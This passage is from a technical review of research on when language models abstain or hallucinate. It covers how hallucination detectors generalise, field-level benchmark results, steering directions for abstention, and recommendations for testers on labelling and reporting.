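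These results are compatible with the 2024 ones because the detectors work on replies that have already been written. A detector can use its own model's knowledge to check whether a statement is true, as one model can when it judges another's answer with P(True). Obeso and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Detectors on larger models did better, and every detector did worse on replies from larger models, which may contain true statements that a smaller model can't confirm. A detector can therefore work well across models without measuring any model's self-knowledge. Predicting a model's errors before it answers depends more on what that model has retained.

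Pooling replies from several models into a single score can also make a detector look better than it is. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested one detector on replies from six models, although its task was to check them against supplied documents. The detector's AUROC on individual models ranged from 0.858 to 0.934. Its AUROC on the pooled replies was 0.028 above the average for the six, because the models' hallucination rates ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%. When rates differ this much, a detector can raise its pooled score just by recognising which model wrote a reply.

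### Detectors on unfamiliar questions

Changing the type of question can hurt a detector's performance more than changing the model. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two of three question sets (TriviaQA, GSM8K maths problems and MedQA medical exam questions) and tested them on the third. A standard linear probe had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.57, barely above guessing. Their own method did better when tested on TriviaQA (0.63), but not clearly better on the other two sets.

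*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors perform near chance when transferred between tasks, even question-answering tasks with a similar structure. It attributes this to the detectors relying on cues specific to a task or dataset. This fits the evidence on question-side information and resembles the result for P(IK), where thresholds trained on trivia failed on some other tasks.

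Obeso and colleagues' detectors carried over much better. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that the detectors hadn't seen, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.87 for two Llama models, about the same as on familiar kinds of question. On competition maths problems they scored 0.85 and 0.86, although they had been trained on names and dates. One likely reason is that the training data was broad and included about 25,000 replies on many subjects from five models. Mrykhin and Malykh's detector was trained on only two question sets, which had very different answer formats.

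A good AUROC doesn't guarantee useful abstention. Without a detector, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. When Obeso and colleagues made it stop and abstain whenever a detector's score crossed a threshold, it became more accurate on the questions it still answered. But meaningfully reducing false answers eliminated about half of the correct ones. Testers also have to reset the threshold for each new subject, using a sample of checked answers.

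### Differences between fields in AA-Omniscience

In the original AA-Omniscience results, the best model depended on the field. Jackson and colleagues report that Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came seventh in science but sixteenth overall, so someone who chose a model for scientific questions by the overall ranking would have passed over it.

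These are differences in net score, which depends on both how much a model knows and when it abstains. A model trained on more case law will have a higher net score in law even if it is no better at recognising the cases it doesn't know. To find out whether self-knowledge varies by field, a tester would have to label the questions in each field and compare balanced scores or AUROCs.

The colour charts on Artificial Analysis' current results page also don't show whether models in general do better in one field than another. Each field has its own colour scale for the net scores, with green for the best model and red for the worst, so the colours only compare models within a field, such as law or health.

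Results by field also need many questions. The 600 published questions give an average of 100 for each of the six fields. If a model gets 40% of them right and 40% wrong, the standard error of its net score is

100 × √((0.4 + 0.4)/100) = 8.9 points.

It would be 2.8 points with the 1,000 questions per field in the original full test. Jackson and colleagues therefore warn against using the published questions for results by field.

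### Long answers, conversations, reasoning and other languages

Most tests of self-knowledge use short questions with short answers, and a good result on these is weak evidence about how well the same method will work on longer text such as a biography. Obeso and colleagues found that detectors trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long replies than detectors trained on long replies, regardless of the number of training examples. Detectors trained on long replies lost less than 0.05 on TriviaQA compared with those trained on short answers. Semantic entropy was also less accurate on long replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.91 on TriviaQA but 0.72 on long factual answers, even with a version adapted to long text.

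When the model or the user makes a mistake in a conversation, the mistake becomes part of the prompt for later questions. One prompt used by Simhi, Herzig and colleagues imitates this by putting three other questions with false answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H, before the real question. With this prompt, Mistral 7B gave wrong answers to 18% of the TriviaQA questions it knew, compared with 5% when the prompt only asked for factual answers. So a model may be unable to reliably answer a question ten turns into a conversation, even if the question counts as known in a new one.

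On reasoning problems, a model may abstain because the problem is long. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that three models abstained more often on logic problems whose proofs had more steps, with a correlation of 0.32. Abstaining for this reason is closer to judging difficulty than to checking memory, so a model that abstains sensibly on proofs may still make up facts such as a person's birthplace.

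There is less evidence on other languages. *CausalAbstain* (2025) tested methods for deciding when a model should abstain in several languages. In one version, the accuracy of GPT-4o's decisions ranged from 63% to 82.5% on the same benchmark, depending on the language. This accuracy didn't track how well the model answered questions in each language, so a tester can't estimate one from the other. AA-Omniscience is entirely in English, so its ranking may not hold in other languages.

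### Whether abstention is one ability

A model may say it can't answer because a question is ambiguous, because it lacks a fact or because a request is harmful. If one internal mechanism produced all three replies, improving one might improve the others. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) looked for such a mechanism, mainly in the small model Qwen3-4B.

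One study used pairs of questions that differ only in the part that should make a model decline to answer. For missing knowledge, the researchers replaced a real name with an invented one, such as *Pride and Prejudice* with *Starlight Reverie* in "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" For ambiguity, they left out a detail such as the year of the *Casino Royale* film. For harm, they took a harmful request and replaced the action and its object with harmless ones. For each kind, they averaged the model's hidden states over 64 questions it should decline and over their 64 partners, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction in the space of hidden states. Adding this direction to the hidden states made the model decline more often, and subtracting it made the model decline less often.

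The researchers compared the directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.19 for missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 for missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. The similarity between random directions in a space this large is usually within about 0.02 of 0, so the overlap is real. But it is small, since even in the most similar pair, one direction accounts for less than 4% of the other (0.19 squared).

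Even so, changing one kind of abstention could affect another. Qwen3-4B originally gave an unsure answer when asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented character. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harm, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Changing the ambiguity direction affected abstention on invented names but not on harmful requests, while changing either of the other two directions affected all three kinds of abstention.

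This suggests that a developer who reduces policy refusals should check whether the model has also become more likely to make things up. The study covers two small models in English and uses only invented names to represent missing knowledge. Itai and colleagues also report that Son and colleagues found a larger shared component between safety refusals and knowledge-based refusals in three models. Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge-based refusals than in the other direction.

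Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for shared structure across ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took the model's highest score for a first token that would begin an answer and subtracted its highest score for one that would begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately". The sign of this margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

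The team then attached an adjustable gate to the parts of each network most related to the margin. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a second pressure pushed every gate open or shut. The parts whose gates resisted this pressure formed the "circuit", which made up 2% to 12% of each network.

In all ten models, parts that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while parts that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the later parts up to threefold cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised the rate of abstentions on answerable ones from 32% to 42%.

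The models share this arrangement but not the specific parts, so a tester would have to locate the circuit again in each model, as the researchers did. They combined three question sets to locate it, so the study can't show whether the same parts handle each kind of unanswerable question.

A small classifier trained on the circuit's activity made better decisions. It carried over without further training to two unfamiliar question sets, and it beat the model's own margin in all 24 comparisons, by 6.9 percentage points on average. On SelfAware, one of those sets, its accuracy was 73% to 80%. Answering every question would have scored 69% if the test kept SelfAware's original mix of questions. The study covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show whether the circuit responds to facts that a model hasn't learned.

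Being good at a task doesn't imply knowing when to abstain, either. *AgentAbstain* (2026) paired tasks that an AI agent should carry out with similar ones on which it should abstain. Across 17 models, success on one version correlated slightly negatively with success on the other, averaging −0.10. For 16 of the 263 pairs, at least 16 of them completed the task, but at most one abstained when it should have.

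The evidence suggests that abstention is several partly connected abilities. Testing whether a model abstains on ambiguous questions or harmful requests therefore can't replace testing whether it abstains when facts are missing.

### Whether tests rank models in the same order

Kirichenko and colleagues found that no model was consistently ahead across AbstentionBench's datasets, which suggests that abstention may not be a single ability. For example, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions but not in general.

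Nguyen and colleagues' results make it possible to measure the agreement, because they report how well each model's margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions on three sets. KUQ asks questions that nobody can answer, without supplying any text. SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue supplies documents but leaves out one that the answer requires. For n models, the rank correlation is

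1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1)),

which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table applies it to the ten models.

| Question sets | Ranked by AUROC | Ranked by abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| KUQ and SQuAD 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| KUQ and MuSiQue | 0.15 | 0.08 |

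Model rankings on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, which both supply text, are fairly similar, but neither closely matches the ranking on KUQ. Qwen 3.5 9B had the highest AUROC on both SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue and the lowest on KUQ. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the low correlations with KUQ don't rule out moderate agreement. Still, they give little reason to trust a ranking based on supplied text when models have to answer from memory.

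### Which comparisons are safe

How much a tester has to redo depends on what has changed.

| Comparison | What the tester should do |
|---|---|
| One model, with and without permission to abstain | Keep the labels if they come from a run that required answers |
| One model before and after an update or further training | Label the questions again |
| Several models on invented names | Keep the labels, and also report over-abstention on real questions |
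| Several models on real facts | Label the questions separately for each model |
| One detector on a new subject or answer format | Check it on new labelled examples and reset the threshold |
| Several models in a new field or language | Run a new test there instead of relying on the old ranking |

Separate labels for each model make a comparison on real facts fairer, but each model is then scored against a different set of known questions. In the example with A and B, a tester could compare them on only the 80 questions that have the same label for both. Both models would then take the same test, but it would leave out the 20 questions that best distinguish self-knowledge from judging difficulty. The tester can avoid choosing between the two comparisons by reporting scores for all the questions and for the 80 alone.

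Readers need enough detail to tell which of these cases applies, so the report should include the exact model version and whether reasoning was switched on. It should also include the full prompts, because small changes in wording had large effects in *Know2Guess*. Some settings may matter less. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact* found no significant effect of temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, and only a modest effect of moving the "Unknown" option in a list.

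Readers need to know which model the labels came from, how many answers the tester sampled, what threshold they used and how many questions they dropped. If there is a detector, readers also need to know which models and question sets its training data came from. The most useful thing to publish is the result for every question, including the model's answer when it was required to give one. Others can then apply a different threshold, analyze each subject separately or calculate another score without running the model again.
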